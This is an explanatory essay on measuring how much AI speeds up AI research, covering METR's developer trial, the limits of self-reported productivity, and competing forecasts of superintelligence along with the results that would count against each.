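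People can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. Models have improved greatly since, so the result is weak evidence of how useful Claude is now, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

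Controlled trials have become harder to run. METR (2026) began a larger one in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, but found severe selection effects, so the speed-up may be much higher for the people and tasks missing from the experiment. METR is redesigning the study, so better measurements may not come soon.

The survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had other faults. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and judged that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

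Even an accurate answer may describe only part of someone's job. If AI makes half of a person's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition for an earlier claim of fourfold productivity. Under this definition, the company should value its AI as much as having employees who, without it, do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. According to the essay, the fourfold claim is very unlikely to be true by that standard.

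Counting output can also mislead. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in earlier years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. AI can write long code, and people now ask for programs they once wouldn't have bothered to write.

If the relationship Greenblatt estimated in spring between engineering speed and AI progress still held, a true 12-fold engineering speed-up would make AI progress 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast. Progress would be 1.7 to 2.0 times as fast if staff overstated their productivity by a factor of two, and 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast if they overstated it by a factor of four. The polls are therefore compatible with both METR's doubling and Ord's lower estimate.

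### What forecasters expect

Several people brought their forecasts forward because of METR's report. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report makes him think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, is much more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that a company will build superintelligence within a year. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

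In its recent updates, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also expects runaway progress fairly soon, according to Naam. Models reached the scenario's end-of-2025 time horizon about four months late, but the research speed-up that METR reports came several months before the scenario's date of early 2027. One possible reason is that AI can help researchers a great deal before it can do long tasks reliably by itself.

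The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, in large part because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. This inference assumes that research resembles mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Much AI research does produce a measurable result, but a large experiment may take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so agents can't try ideas as freely as they can try proofs.

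The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Different beliefs about the feedback loop could account for a gap of this size. A milestone that would arrive at the end of 2040 at the old pace would still arrive in about 2040 if the pace has doubled but soon falls back. It would arrive at the end of 2033 if the pace stays doubled, and in mid-2029 if the pace keeps doubling every year. Forecasters who accept METR's measurement can therefore differ by about four and a half years over whether the pace will stay doubled or keep doubling, and by about eleven if one expects the speed-up to fade and another expects the pace to keep doubling.

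Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree with the faster forecasts about how quickly AI will have effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. But they think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work. So if test scores rose rapidly while businesses adopted AI slowly, that would refute neither their view nor Greenblatt's.

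Naam's evidence that the length of tasks AI can do reliably inside OpenAI is growing slowly covers only four months, which is too short to establish a lasting gap. But it measures the right thing, because AI can take over research only if it can do researchers' actual work.

The forecasts are specific enough to say what would count against them:

| Forecast | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
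| Greenblatt | No superintelligence by the end of 2028 |
| Todd's extrapolation | People still lead most of Anthropic's research after mid-2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Progress at the leading companies is no faster at the end of 2027 than now |
| Patel | The best human AI researchers still outperform AI at the end of 2028 |
| Erdil | AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Organisations change as quickly as the models improve |
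| Naam | Reliable task lengths at OpenAI start growing as fast as METR's |

In an older forecast, Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this forecast will be clearly wrong by mid-2027. For early 2027, the essay predicts more modest progress, with AI that makes research engineering about twice as fast and succeeds more often than not on tasks that take an Anthropic engineer a full day. OpenAI's agents would still have to improve to reach that level, since in October they completed about a third of the tasks that take its researchers four to eight hours.

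Probabilities are harder to prove wrong than dates. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives superintelligence a one in three chance within a year while the other gives it 5 per cent. If the year passes without it, the first forecaster's share of that person's trust should fall only from 50 to 41 per cent. The pace of Anthropic's next few models, or the share of research that AI completes without help, would distinguish between the two forecasts much sooner.
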